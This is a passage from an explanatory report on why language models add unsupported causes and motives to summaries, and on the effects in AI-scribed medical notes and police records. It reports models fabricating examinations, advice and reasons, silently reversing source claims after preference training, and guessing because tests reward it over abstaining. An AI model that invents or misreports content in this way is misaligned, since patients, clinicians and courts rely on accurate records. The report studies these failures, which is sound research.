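In a longer text, a model may have several events to choose from when it explains a result. de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives*, tested whether the model's choice depends on *aspect*, the verb form that presents an event as finished or still going on. In one of their 16 stories, Rob and Alisha are doing housework. Rob either "washed the dishes" or "was washing the dishes", and then Alisha starts arranging flowers in a special vase. After several sentences about her terrible day, the story ends with a sudden loud noise, and the model has to answer "Why was there a loud noise?"

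Rob could have dropped a plate if he was still washing up, but if he had finished, the vase is the better guess. People take this difference into account, and so did the seven models in the study, which included GPT-4o. When Rob was still washing up, most of the models blamed the dishes less often than people did. When he had finished, about a third of people still blamed the dishes, and all seven models were much less likely to do so.

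In these stories, people were readier than the models to infer a cause from an event several sentences back, even one that the verb presented as finished. This counts against a simple claim that models infer more causes than people do. De Langis and colleagues suggest that people try harder to make a story coherent, or that the models lose track of the earlier event. In a separate task, the models completed word fragments with a word from the first event less often at the end of the story than just after the event, which fits the second explanation.

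The models' answers were not necessarily cautious, though. The question asked for a cause, and a model that didn't mention the dishes could still attribute the noise to the vase. The story doesn't say that the vase fell, so "Alisha dropped the vase" would be as much of an invention as "Rob broke a plate". People's answers weren't obviously better, since washing-up that was already finished is a fairly weak explanation for a later noise.

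Another result from the same study suggests that models infer too much. The researchers asked whether "Lena downstairs" was true after a story in which she "was running" down the stairs. This wording leaves open whether she reached the bottom, so they counted "false" as the correct answer. People gave that answer 61% of the time and the models 35%. When the story said that she "ran" down the stairs, people and models both accepted "Lena downstairs" 88% of the time. The models seem to have treated many unfinished actions as finished. A summariser that does this might turn "Mr Hill was leaving when the nurse called him back" into "Mr Hill left".

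More recent models also miss many causes in long texts. Saklad, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?*, collected 292 academic papers that each contained a diagram of causes and effects. They removed the diagrams and asked ten models to reconstruct them from the text. Claude Opus 4.5, the best overall, scored 0.85 out of 1 for the accuracy of the links it drew but only 0.31 for the share of original links it found. GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar scores, so all three left out far more causal links than they made up.

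That is mildly reassuring about invention, but the test differs from summarising a ward note. The papers discuss causes at length, so a model has plenty of real ones to report. The scoring gave partial credit for loose matches, so a score of 0.85 doesn't mean that 15% of the links were invented. Some omissions were also reasonable, because about 12% of the items in the diagrams did not appear in the text and a model would have had to guess them.

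Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support*, argue that models confuse the order of words with the order of causes. When a text mentions event A before event B, a model uses A to estimate how likely B is, even if the two are unrelated. They add that the distance between two events and the amount of irrelevant detail also affect which causes a model identifies. The results on distant causes are consistent with this argument, but the theoretical case does not fully support the claim in the title. Any text can be described as a series of predictions from earlier words, and a model that makes such predictions could still learn that one event following another is often a coincidence.

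### Tests that ask for a cause

All of these experiments gave the model a reason to think about causes, as the table shows.

| Test | What the model received | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Kementchedjhieva and colleagues | a sentence with "because" | which person the pronoun referred to |
| Huynh and colleagues | the start of a sentence, ending in "because" | the pronoun, and whether the reason made sense |
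| Cai and colleagues, verbs | the start of a sentence, ending in "because" | which person the pronoun referred to |
| Cai and colleagues, inferences | a passage and a yes-or-no question | how often the model accepted the inference |
| de Langis and colleagues | a story and a "why" question | which event the model named |
| Saklad and colleagues | a paper and an instruction to map its causes | which links the model found, missed or made up |

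A model that completes "Gary feared Anna because" has to supply a reason. Its answer shows what it treats as the cause, but not whether it would have written "because" on its own. The question about Sharon's foot is the closest to ordinary summarising, since it contains no causal word. Even there, the researchers proposed the inference and the model only had to accept or reject it, whereas a model writing a summary would have to come up with the cut foot itself.

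Researchers could measure how often models add causes unprompted by giving them short notes like Mr Hill's and asking only for a summary. They could then change the order of two events, replace "spoke to" with "criticised", or add a second "that", and count how often the summary includes a cause that the note doesn't. Human summaries of the same notes would show whether models add more causes than people do. None of the experiments above does this, so they can't support a claim either way.

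They do suggest what happens once a model has started an explanation. ChatGPT's reasons were almost always about Anna after "feared" and never about her after "scared". If a model changes "A nurse spoke to him" to "A nurse criticised him" and then writes "because", the reason that follows will probably be about Mr Hill.

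## Why do models supply an explanation instead of leaving a gap?

A model that has written "Mr Hill left the ward because" has to give a reason to finish the sentence, but it could have put a full stop after "ward". Its training sets the probability of each choice. Researchers have proposed several explanations for why training might favour the longer sentence, and have tested some of them by experiment, though almost never on causes or motives.

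### One word at a time

Let *x* be the source and *y*₁, *y*₂, ..., *y*ₙ the tokens of a summary. The *chain rule* gives the probability of the whole summary:

> P(y₁, ..., yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × ... × P(yₙ | x, y₁, ..., yₙ₋₁)

The probability of a summary is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the source and the summary so far. The source can therefore influence every word, but none of these probabilities measures whether the source supports the clause that the words form. An unsupported clause can be very probable if clauses like it usually follow sources like this one.

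Suppose that after "Mr Hill left the ward" a model gives a full stop a probability of 0.7, "because" 0.2 and everything else 0.1. If the program picks tokens at random in these proportions, one summary in five will continue with "because". The probabilities of the possible continuations then have to add up to 1, whether or not the note contains a reason. Say that they are these:

| Continuation | Probability |
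|---|---|
| he was frustrated | 0.4 |
| the nurse had sent him home | 0.3 |
| he had an appointment elsewhere | 0.2 |
| he felt better | 0.1 |

Suppose too that the figures are accurate, so that 40% of patients with a note like this one were frustrated. A model that always states the likeliest motive is then wrong 60% of the time. A model that picks among the four at random, in proportion to their probabilities, is right with probability 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.3, so it is wrong 70% of the time. "Frustrated" is therefore the best guess, but it is still more likely to be false than true, and even when it is true, it is unfaithful to the note.

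The chain rule allows a model to write "for reasons the note does not give" instead of inventing a reason, and a model would often do so if training had made that phrase likely. The rule shows how an unsupported reason can get into a summary, but not why one should be probable. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) warn against blaming word-by-word generation itself, since people also speak one word at a time. They argue that errors arise because developers fit a model to the overall distribution of text.

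Some facts in that text follow no pattern, and the researchers' main example is birthdays. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, their theory predicts that a model fresh from this first stage of training will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the work, adds that such errors are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

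Mr Hill's reason for leaving is a bit like a birthday, since no general pattern reveals it. But the theory doesn't quite cover his case, because Kalai and colleagues set aside errors that nobody can judge from the prompt and response alone, and nobody can tell from the ward note whether he was frustrated. The theory applies to invented motives only if unsupported statements count as errors even when they may be true.

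### Learning from summaries that add facts

Developers often train summarisers on human-written summaries, which can contain facts missing from the source. If a journalist's summary includes "2016" and the article doesn't, training still makes the model more likely to write "2016" when it summarises that article. Maynez and colleagues point out that such training rewards a model for matching the human summary word by word, which doesn't necessarily make its summaries faithful to the source.

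Their figures fit the idea that models learn to add things. All three annotators found an extrinsic hallucination in 73.1% of the journalists' summaries, and in 63.3% to 71.5% of the summaries from the four systems. Intrinsic hallucinations, which misuse the article's own material, appeared in 7.4% of the journalists' summaries but in 16.9% to 19.9% of the systems'. So the systems added outside material about as often as the journalists they learned from, but misused the article's material more than twice as often.

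This is a correlation, however. All four systems learned from the same BBC summaries, and Maynez and colleagues did not train a comparison system on examples without additions. They also attribute part of the problem to the models themselves.

Better evidence comes from changing the training data. *TrueBrief* (2026) trains small models on pairs of better and worse summaries. This improves faithfulness, but the benefit shrinks when the researchers inject much more hallucination into the reference data. The training penalty that Cao and colleagues used likewise changed how much their summariser added and how much of that was true. These experiments support the idea that the quality of training examples is a cause of unfaithful summaries in general.

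Extending this to motives assumes that human summaries often contain reasons the source lacks. For example, a nurse might write "frustrated" because of how Mr Hill looked. If a developer pairs her note with a transcript of their conversation, training will reward the model for stating a mood that the transcript doesn't show. None of these studies counts such reasons in the human summaries, so nobody knows how many such examples a typical model has learned from.

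### Background knowledge that overrides the source

Models sometimes replace false details in a source with true ones. In *Harmful Factuality*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) swapped some of the names, places and dates in 1,000 Wikipedia texts for false ones. One method added random noise to a word's numerical representation and took the nearest other word, which might turn "Einstein" into "Bohr". The other had a language model choose a plausible substitute. Eight models then summarised the altered texts, rephrased them or answered questions about them. In the paper's example, a student's essay calls Confucius a US philosopher of the Civil War period, and the summary calls him Chinese without mentioning the change.

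With the first method, GPT-4o's summaries restored the true item in 5.35% of cases. The smaller GPT-4o-mini did so about half as often, and the 8B Llama model did so about twice as often as the 1B version. Larger models have learned more facts that they can use to make corrections. The false item's position in the text mattered even more. GPT-4o corrected 11.81% of the false items in the first quarter of a text, 2.35% in the middle half and 0.97% in the last quarter. Wikipedia articles tend to put their most important facts first, so this pattern may be due as much to the texts as to the model.

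These experiments establish that background knowledge can override a source, because the researchers planted the errors and could see which ones disappeared. But the models contradicted the source rather than adding to it, and the tests covered only named items. If the ward note recorded that Mr Hill left to water a neighbour's tomatoes, a model might replace this with a more usual reason, such as impatience, but Li and colleagues did not test causes or motives.

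There is also reason to doubt that overriding explains most invented motives. For *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents that differed only in whether one claim agreed or conflicted with what models generally treat as true. When simply asked for a summary, every model they tested summarised the conflicting version less faithfully, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. On political, moral and other subjective questions, the gap was close to zero. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that a model overrides a source only when it has a confident belief of its own. No training data covers Mr Hill's morning, so a model has no such belief with which to override the note. If it draws on general knowledge about hospital patients, it is filling a gap, which may well be a different process.

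### A preference for the typical

General knowledge favours ordinary explanations, even where the text points to an unusual one. Liu, Oh and Demberg (2026), in *Unpredictable But Expected*, tested this with sentences in which Mary digs a hole with either a shovel or a fork. When the text introduces Mary as a surprising person, people tend to find the fork sentence easier to read by its end. They seem to expect something more worth mentioning than a shovel.

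The researchers measured the probability of each word in nine language models. Describing Mary as surprising raised the probability of "fork", but "shovel" was still more likely on average in every model and in all four kinds of context. The researchers suggest this is because Mary could use any number of odd tools, and the probability is spread across all of them, so no single one becomes more likely than "shovel".

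The same arithmetic could apply to motives. Suppose a note implies an 80% chance that a patient left for one of ten unusual reasons, all equally likely, and a 20% chance that the patient left out of ordinary frustration. Each unusual reason has only an 8% chance, so frustration is the most likely single reason. A model that always picks the most likely reason will state frustration and be wrong four times out of five.

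Models do respond to the context in other ways. When Liu and colleagues had them complete the sentence repeatedly, their completions were more varied if Mary was surprising. The models' score on a standard measure of variety rose from 1.77 to 2.04, while people's rose from 1.62 to 2.56. So a model that samples its words won't always choose the shovel.

The study's last experiment comes closest to showing models inventing explanations. The researchers asked reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, to judge how expected the odd detail was, then had another model label the steps in 760 summaries of this reasoning. Depending on the kind of context, 46% to 77% of the summaries justified the detail by adding something that the text didn't imply. One suggested that a child, or someone with few resources, might be using the fork. This shows that models readily invent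 circumstances to make an odd fact fit. Judging how expected a detail is encourages such additions, though, and the study doesn't show whether models would also make them when summarizing the text.

### Attending to the source and still going beyond it

A model might add things because it has lost track of the source. Researchers can look for signs of this in *attention*, the mechanism that weights parts of the input as a model produces each token. In *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization*, Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk (2026) measured how models spread attention over the source in machine translation and summarising.

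In the worst translation errors, the output had nothing to do with the source sentence, and the model's attention stayed on the same spot from one word to the next. In a correct translation, it would have moved around. A detector that used this pattern scored 0.957 on these errors, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only 0.672 on translations that were partly unrelated to the source.

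In summarising, the trace was barely detectable. An attention-based detector averaged 57.4% balanced accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing and 72.1% for a model trained to check summaries. Onyshchuk and colleagues infer that an unfaithful summariser can attend to the right passage and still misrepresent it. Mr Hill's summary fits that description, since "stormed out" replaces a word in the note.

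The inference is reasonable, but it rests on a detector's failure to find a difference in attention. The researchers averaged over the many separate attention patterns in each layer, so a better measure might find one. They also used T5, a small and fairly old model, to measure attention on an existing collection of labelled summaries, so the pattern they measured may not be that of the system that made the error. The study weakens the idea that unfaithful summarisers simply ignore the source, but it doesn't identify what they do instead.

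### Rewards for a complete answer

Kalai and colleagues argue that later training and testing encourage models to keep guessing. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but never lower it, however unsure the model is. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues make the same argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026).

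Suppose a test asked why Mr Hill left, and "frustrated" had a 0.4 chance of being correct. The best response would depend on the penalty for a wrong answer:

| Points for a wrong answer | Expected score for "frustrated" | Score for "not recorded" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 | 0 |
| −4 | 0.4 − 2.4 = −2.0 | 0 |

With a penalty of *k* points for a wrong answer, answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above *k*/(*k* + 1). *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses a penalty of 4 to test systems that answer questions from documents, so a system gains by answering only when it is more than 80% sure. If a motive has a 40% chance of being right, not answering is the better choice under any penalty above two-thirds of a point.

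The argument is sound, but it shows only what a test rewards, not what a model has learned from it. In a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala, one of the paper's authors, described the work as "entirely theoretical". Later experiments have examined a related question, whether models weigh the odds when the prompt states the scoring rule. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, asked 12 versions of small open models short factual questions. Telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the required confidence from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Moon reports that four leading models in the *Nature* paper did abstain more as the required confidence rose, but at 75% and 90% all of them would have scored higher by never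 answering.

Summarising differs from these tests because there is no answer key for why Mr Hill left. Developers instead train models on preferences, in which a person or another model picks the better of two responses. A judge who doesn't check the source closely might well prefer the summary with the fuller story. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) notes that existing collections of human preferences often overlook factuality, even when annotators are told to consider it. This makes it plausible that preference training rewards invented reasons, but it doesn't measure whether that happens.

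Zahraei and colleagues compared versions of the same model at successive training stages and found that preference training can make summaries less faithful. After training on example answers, the 70B Tulu 3 model was 4.2 points less faithful to documents that conflicted with its beliefs. After preference training, the gap was 31.2 points. On safety-related topics, the share of summaries that silently reversed the document's claim rose from 6.2% to 46.9%.

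They then changed the training data of a smaller model. Removing the safety examples made its summaries of safety-related documents 7.5 points more faithful after preference training. In another run, they rebuilt the preference pairs so that the faithful summary was always the preferred one, and the overall gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. These results support a causal link, but not a simple one, because the model that supplies Tulu 3's training rewards scored the faithful summary higher in 97.4% of pairs on subjective topics and 78.6% on safety topics.

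*TrueBrief* shows that preference training doesn't always reduce faithfulness. Zahraei and colleagues studied cases where models suppress or reverse a source's claims, which they distinguish from inventing new ones. The strongest experimental evidence about training rewards therefore concerns a different error from the one in Mr Hill's summary. Researchers could test the link directly by training two models on the same summaries, one with judges who reward stated reasons and one with judges who reward admitted gaps, and then counting the unsupported motives in each model's output.

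### Several motives for one act

Motives also invite guesses because people normally infer them by *abduction*, choosing the hypothesis that best explains what they have observed. *Inferring Latent Intentions* (Quan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on this kind of reasoning in two stages. The model first selects the most probable intention behind someone's behaviour, then draws a conclusion from the behaviour and the intention together.

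Quan and colleagues give the example of a company takeover. Just before the signing, the head of the target company cancels the meeting and announces that the firm is considering all its options. The press reports that the board has talked to another bidder, and the company's lawyers ask for more time without naming a new date. The company may want a bidding war, or it may need longer to check the deal. Their imagined adviser settles on the first explanation and recommends a slightly better offer with a firm deadline.

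That advice follows only if the company wants a bidding war. The researchers' formal definition requires the observations to entail the chosen intention. In this example they don't, because a company that needed more time could have done the same things. Abduction selects the best of the explanations considered, which may still be a poor one.

A best guess is useful to an adviser who has to act, and Quan and colleagues' experiments also required one. Six language models each received a secret word, which was the same for five of them and different for the sixth, the spy. After each round of descriptions, every player had to vote for a suspect. Across the tournament, spies that first inferred the other players' roles won 13.75% of their games, compared with 9.58% for spies that did not. The result suggests that guessing at hidden roles helps in a game with two possible roles and a definite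 answer. The researchers acknowledge that these roles are a much simplified version of intention.

The ward note gives no motive for Mr Hill's leaving, and it barely helps to choose between the candidates. By Bayes' rule, a motive's probability after reading the note is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by how well it predicts the note's contents. A man would have left the ward whether he was frustrated, had been sent home by the nurse or had an appointment elsewhere. If all four candidate motives predict the note equally well, their probabilities stay at 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A summary that calls Mr Hill frustrated because of those probabilities presents a statistic about patients in general as a fact about him.

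## How do invented explanations affect medical notes?

Many doctors now use AI scribes to draft notes from recordings of consultations, so a scribe's guess about why a patient did something can become part of the patient's record. Prictor (2026) writes in *We need to regulate the ‘Wild West’ of medical AI scribes* that around 40% of general practitioners (GPs) in Australia may use them. There is good evidence that scribes invent names, examinations and advice, but there are only a few known cases of invented reasons and no count of how often they occur.

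### From conversation to record

*Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) describes a commercial scribe called Suki, which retrieves information about the patient and the visit from the electronic health record and uses speech-recognition software to transcribe the conversation. A language model then summarises the transcript as a structured note suited to the doctor's specialty. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* describes a scribe that Singapore General Hospital built for itself, which also goes from speech to transcript to note, using GPT-4o. The doctor then has to read, correct and sign the draft.

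*For the record*, a 2026 review of this software in dentistry and other healthcare, separates the two main steps. Transcription only has to reproduce what people said, but writing the note requires judgement about what to include. A model is most likely to invent a reason at the second step. If a patient mentions a cough and later mentions that he has stopped his tablets, a model that puts both into one sentence could join them with "and" or with "because of", and "because of" would add a reason he didn't give.

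Doctors differ widely in how much of the draft they change. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), 31 physicians at a California health system used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes over two months in 2024. Editing data were available for 960 of these. The physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unchanged. Some of those notes may have needed no changes, so the figure doesn't show how many errors got through.

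Later readers of a signed note usually have no recording to compare it with. They may include other doctors, since scribes also draft referral letters and discharge summaries. *CuraView* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) describes discharge summaries as the main guide to a patient's medication and follow-up after leaving hospital. MDLinx's *‘Please, please proofread your AI notes’* lists three uses of notes outside medicine: life and disability insurance, requests for adjustments at work, and legal proceedings. *Is AI A-OK?*, written for Australian GPs, explains that when a GP and a patient disagree about a consultation, courts often prefer the GP's account if the record supports it. An invented reason in the record could therefore be used as evidence against a patient who disputes it.

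### An audit of three scribes

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, which they call A, B and C. Of the consultations, 57 were recorded in Britain between real clinicians and actors, 45 were simulated American outpatient visits, and 40 were scenarios the researchers wrote. The researchers used two of Scribe A's templates, so it wrote two notes for nearly every consultation, and the three scribes produced 565 notes in total.

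Claude Opus 5 searched every note twelve times, eleven times for one particular kind of error and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 errors, and the researchers kept the 5,898 that it rated as being of high or medium importance. For each of these, Claude Opus 5 and a model from a different developer, GPT-5.5, read the whole note and the whole transcript. The researchers told both models to refute the proposed error if they could defensibly do so. When the two models disagreed, GPT-5.4 decided. After this review, 618 errors remained, about one in ten of the 5,898.

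These 618 findings came from 177 notes, so 31.3% of all the notes contained at least one verified failure. The rates for the three products were 21.3%, 40.4% and 42.3%, but Fox and colleagues warn against ranking them, partly because Scribe A received transcripts while the other two received replayed audio. Several searches often found the same mistake, so the researchers estimate that there were about 265 distinct errors.

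Two clinicians checked samples without knowing what the models had decided. A physician co-author upheld 20 of 21 verified findings, and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12. They also judged all 13 refuted findings in their samples to be genuine errors. Those 13 came from a set the models had rated as important, so the count of 618 probably leaves out many real errors. But the clinicians rejected only one of the 46 findings they saw, and the researchers acknowledge that people may tend to agree when asked to confirm an error.

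The audit involved no real patients and no notes written by clinicians, so it can't show whether scribes do worse than doctors. The researchers sell tools for evaluating AI systems, though they used none of their own products in the audit.

### Examinations and advice that never happened

Fox and colleagues sorted most of the findings into 17 groups with similar descriptions. The largest, with 111 findings, concerns allergies and medication lists. Four others are closer to invented explanations:

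| Group | Findings | Consultations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 34 | the recording of a patient's name is inaudible, and the note calls the patient "Gemzar", a chemotherapy brand |
| Examination recorded for a remote consultation | 42 | 10 | a clinician on the telephone mentions being unable to examine the patient, and the note has an examination section describing a rash |
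| Planned test recorded as done | 32 | 11 | an ECG (a heart tracing) that reception still has to book appears as performed |
| Advice never given, or symptoms never asked about | 20 | 8 | a clinician asks whether a previous doctor explained the risks of aspirin, and the note records that advice as given that day |

Most of these additions are as ordinary as "the delay" in the summary about Mr Hill, since patients have names, doctors examine rashes, and people who take aspirin are told about its risks. Fox and colleagues conclude that the scribes filled unknowns with invented details instead of flagging them, but they did not count how often the scribes flagged unknowns. The scribes also had no patient records, which would normally supply a name and sex. Excluding the invented identities and a group of invented dates lowers the share of notes with a verified failure to 24.8%.

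The layout of a medical note may encourage some of these additions. *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* uses the term "hallucinated compliance" for standard sections that appear in a note although nobody discussed or performed what they describe. A heading for the physical examination can prompt a model to write something under it, much as the word "because" can prompt it to supply a reason.

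Routine medical wording can also imply a conversation that never took place. In *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, a clinician asked "could you hear any voices" and was pleased that the scribe wrote "denied auditory hallucinations". That was a fair translation, but "denied" suggests that someone asked. If nobody had, the next psychiatrist might wrongly think a colleague had already ruled the symptom out.

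Official tests have found invented events too. *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* reports that the auditor general of Ontario, Canada, examined tests of 20 AI scribes the government had approved for purchase. Nine hallucinated patient information, and the report's examples include nonexistent referrals for blood tests or therapy. Futurism's *Tell Me, Doc* quotes a minister's reply that the tests were part of a review stage, not operational use, but the auditor general said around 5,000 Ontario doctors were using scribes. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports similar concerns from Healthwatch, the patients' watchdog in England, though these are more about transcription errors than invented events.

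### Why the audit has no group for causes

None of the 17 groups consists of invented causes or motives. The scribes may have rarely invented any, but the audit was also poorly suited to finding them.

None of the eleven targeted searches was for causes or motives. The searches for made-up content and for anything else could have found them, but only if the model flagged them without being asked to look for them specifically. The researchers also chose not to search for stigmatising language, which would include labels such as "non-compliant". They expected only about six notes to contain it, citing Taylor and colleagues, whose physicians reported bias in 1.1% of notes.

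The grouping method could also have hidden invented causes. It formed a group only when at least ten findings had similar descriptions, so nine invented motives could not have formed one. A larger number could have been scattered among groups about medication, diabetes or family history. Another 55 findings belong to no group.

In a passage where the transcript was marked as uncertain, a scribe gave a reason and a date for a patient's stopping a medicine. Both reviewing models upheld this as a fabrication, but it was the one verified finding that the physician rejected, because the transcript was too unclear to show that the scribe had made the reason up. An appendix mentions related findings about a "misattributed cause" among those without a group, so invented causes did occur. In the consultation notes that Asgari and colleagues studied, where the doctors had a category for invented causes,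 they made up a tenth of the hallucinated sentences.

The reviewing models may have dismissed others. They were instructed to exclude anything that was "justified clinical inference", a normal documentation convention or clinically immaterial, and to refute any finding they were uncertain about. Suppose a note reads "stopped the tablets because of side effects" and the patient gave no reason. A reviewer could call that a justified inference, since side effects are a common reason for stopping tablets. Fox and colleagues do not report how many of the 5,898 proposed errors concerned causes, so there is no way to calculate how many of those the models refuted.

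The audit did not search specifically for invented causes, and its instructions probably led to some being dismissed. It is therefore weak evidence that scribes rarely invent causes. The researchers have published all 618 findings with quotations from the transcripts, so someone could at least count the invented causes that were not dismissed.

### One instruction changed

Fox and colleagues also tested how much the reviewers' instructions affected the count. They had Claude Opus 5 review 115 of the notes again, with 1,295 proposed errors. The model, evidence and settings stayed the same, but the new instruction was to keep an error if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable.

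| Reviewer | Instruction | Proposed errors verified | Notes with a verified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | refute if defensible | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | refute if defensible | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with GPT-5.4 settling disagreements | refute if defensible | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | keep if worth correcting | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The researchers call the first instruction strict and the second lenient because the first makes proposed errors harder to confirm. But the first is more lenient toward the notes themselves, since a reviewer who refutes errors whenever possible accepts more of what the scribe wrote, including reasonable inferences. On this reading, the result agrees with the Augnito study, where accepting clinical inference also lowered the error rate.

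The change moved 902 of the proposed errors from refuted to verified, and none the other way. Replacing one reviewing model with the other made much less difference, and adding a second model and a tiebreak made almost none. But the two instructions differ in several ways, including how they treat inference, how important an error has to be and what to do when in doubt. The rise from 9.3% to 79.0% therefore doesn't show how many errors the models had dismissed as reasonable inference. Neither figure can be taken as the true rate, because nobody has an independent list of the errors in these notes.

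### Notes by physicians

Physicians also put things in notes that the recording doesn't support. Palm and colleagues took 97 real visits in five specialties from Suki's database. For each visit, Suki's AI generated one note and a specialist physician wrote another. Two clinicians then rated both notes without knowing which was which, and answered yes or no on whether any inaccuracies were due to hallucinated content. They flagged hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01).

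The physicians had not been at the visits and worked from the same recordings and transcripts as the scribe. That makes the comparison fairer but less like ordinary practice. A doctor who saw the patient wince might record pain that nobody mentioned, and a reviewer with only the recording could mistake this for a hallucination. Each specialty had only one physician writing notes, so one careless writer could have affected the result. The researchers have ties to Suki, and the notes date from October 2024.

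A yes-or-no question doesn't reveal what the hallucinations were, so the study can't show whether scribes invent more reasons than physicians do. The 31% is close to the audit's 31.3% only by coincidence, because the audit's figure includes omissions and misplaced text. Ye and colleagues cite another comparison with a similar result, in which discharge summaries by language models averaged 2.91 errors and those by physicians 1.82. Those counts also include omissions.

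The clinicians in the Suki study still preferred the AI note more often than the physician's, by 47% to 39%. They rated the AI notes as more thorough and better organised, though less accurate. An invented reason could easily make a note seem more thorough.

### A false cause in a letter

The clearest published case of a false cause in a real patient's record comes from Australia. ABC News reported it in August 2026, and jmason.ie's *Error by AI scribe during medical appointment leaves patient devastated* (2026) quotes the central passage. After kidney stone surgery, Rebecca Green read her specialist's letter to her GP. According to the letter, she microdosed mushrooms, which could have caused earlier bleeding around her kidneys. In the ABC article, which Phoenixz reposted on a discussion site, Green says that she has never taken mushrooms and recalls being "gobsmacked and in tears". Gefen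 (2026), in *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record*, also describes the drug use as fabricated.

These reports don't establish how the cause got into the letter. The scribe may have written the whole sentence. Or it may have added only the drug use, by inventing it or mistranscribing another word, and the specialist may then have reasonably inferred that the drug use caused the bleeding.

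Cases about patients' decisions are harder to find. Taylor and colleagues list one error that comes close, in which a scribe confused a medicine the patient had stopped years earlier with one stopped the day before, but that error concerns which medicine was stopped and when, not why. Apart from the disputed finding in the audit, there is no known published case of a scribe inventing a patient's reason for stopping a drug, and there is none for missing an appointment or refusing care.

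### How a false reason could spread

Suppose Mr Hill tells his GP that he stopped taking ramipril, a blood-pressure drug, in March. He stopped because it gave him a dry cough, a well-known side effect, but the conversation moves on before he explains. The AI scribe writes "Stopped ramipril because he felt well", and the GP signs the note. Her signature is the main safeguard at this point. Fox and colleagues explain that a scribe that summarises a consultation for a clinician to review is not a medical device in Great Britain, and that this classification depends on the review.

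In June a second GP finds that Mr Hill's blood pressure is high. She reads the note, explains that high blood pressure often causes no symptoms, and prescribes ramipril again. The cough comes back. A third doctor finds no side effect in the record, suspects a chest infection and orders an X-ray. The invented reason has led to a wrong treatment and contributed to a wrong diagnosis, although both doctors responded sensibly to what they read.

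Mr Hill stops the tablets a second time, and someone writes "again non-compliant with medication". When he later goes into hospital, a model summarises his record, which now contains the guess from March, and includes "history of poor compliance". Hospital staff may take his complaints less seriously, and an insurer may conclude that he neglects his health.

Any of these people could have caught the error. The first GP could have noticed that Mr Hill had given no reason. The second could have asked him why he stopped, but the invented reason made that question seem unnecessary.

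### Harm observed and harm predicted

Nobody has published a verified case in which a patient was physically injured because a scribe invented a reason. In Green's case, the observed harm is her distress and a false statement about drug use in a letter to her GP. She worries that errors people don't spot could harm their health, career or insurance, but the reports do not describe any of these happening to her.

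Most other evidence consists of predictions about harm. The physicians in Taylor and colleagues' study assessed 356 drafts of their own notes and found hallucinations in 41 (11.5%). They rated the possible harm on a scale from 0 to 5, where 5 meant a serious and imminent risk, and gave nine of the hallucinations a 4 or 5. Those ratings describe what might happen if nobody corrected the draft, but the physicians had noticed these errors. *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures*, a 2026 study of clinicians' online discussions, also identified ways errors could lead to harm but found no independently verified harm to patients.

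The lack of verified injuries is weak evidence that invented reasons are harmless, because such cases would be hard to identify. Someone would have to suspect that the reason was invented and compare it with the recording, and some vendors delete their recordings. Green knew the letter was wrong because she had never taken mushrooms. But Mr Hill might read that he stopped his tablets because he felt well, remember that he did feel better without them, and see nothing to correct.

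## How do invented explanations affect police, court and social-care records?

A police report might say "He reached into his pocket" or "He reached for a weapon". The second sentence adds a purpose to the movement and implies that there was a weapon. If an officer then fired a Taser at the man, the second sentence also supplies a justification, although the man may only have been reaching for his phone.

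A person's intention can decide which offence they have committed. In England and Wales, the maximum sentence for wounding someone is life in prison if the attacker intended to cause serious harm and five years if not, even if the injury is the same. Police officers' stated reasons also matter, because officers usually need reasonable grounds for suspicion before they search someone in the street and have to explain what threat they perceived if they use force.

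An officer who saw the movement could properly write "I thought he was reaching for a weapon", because a court has to consider what the officer believed. If a model, which has no such belief to report, drafts the sentence, the officer has to decide whether it matches what he or she thought at the time. The officer may misjudge this, because people easily remember an inferred cause as something they saw.

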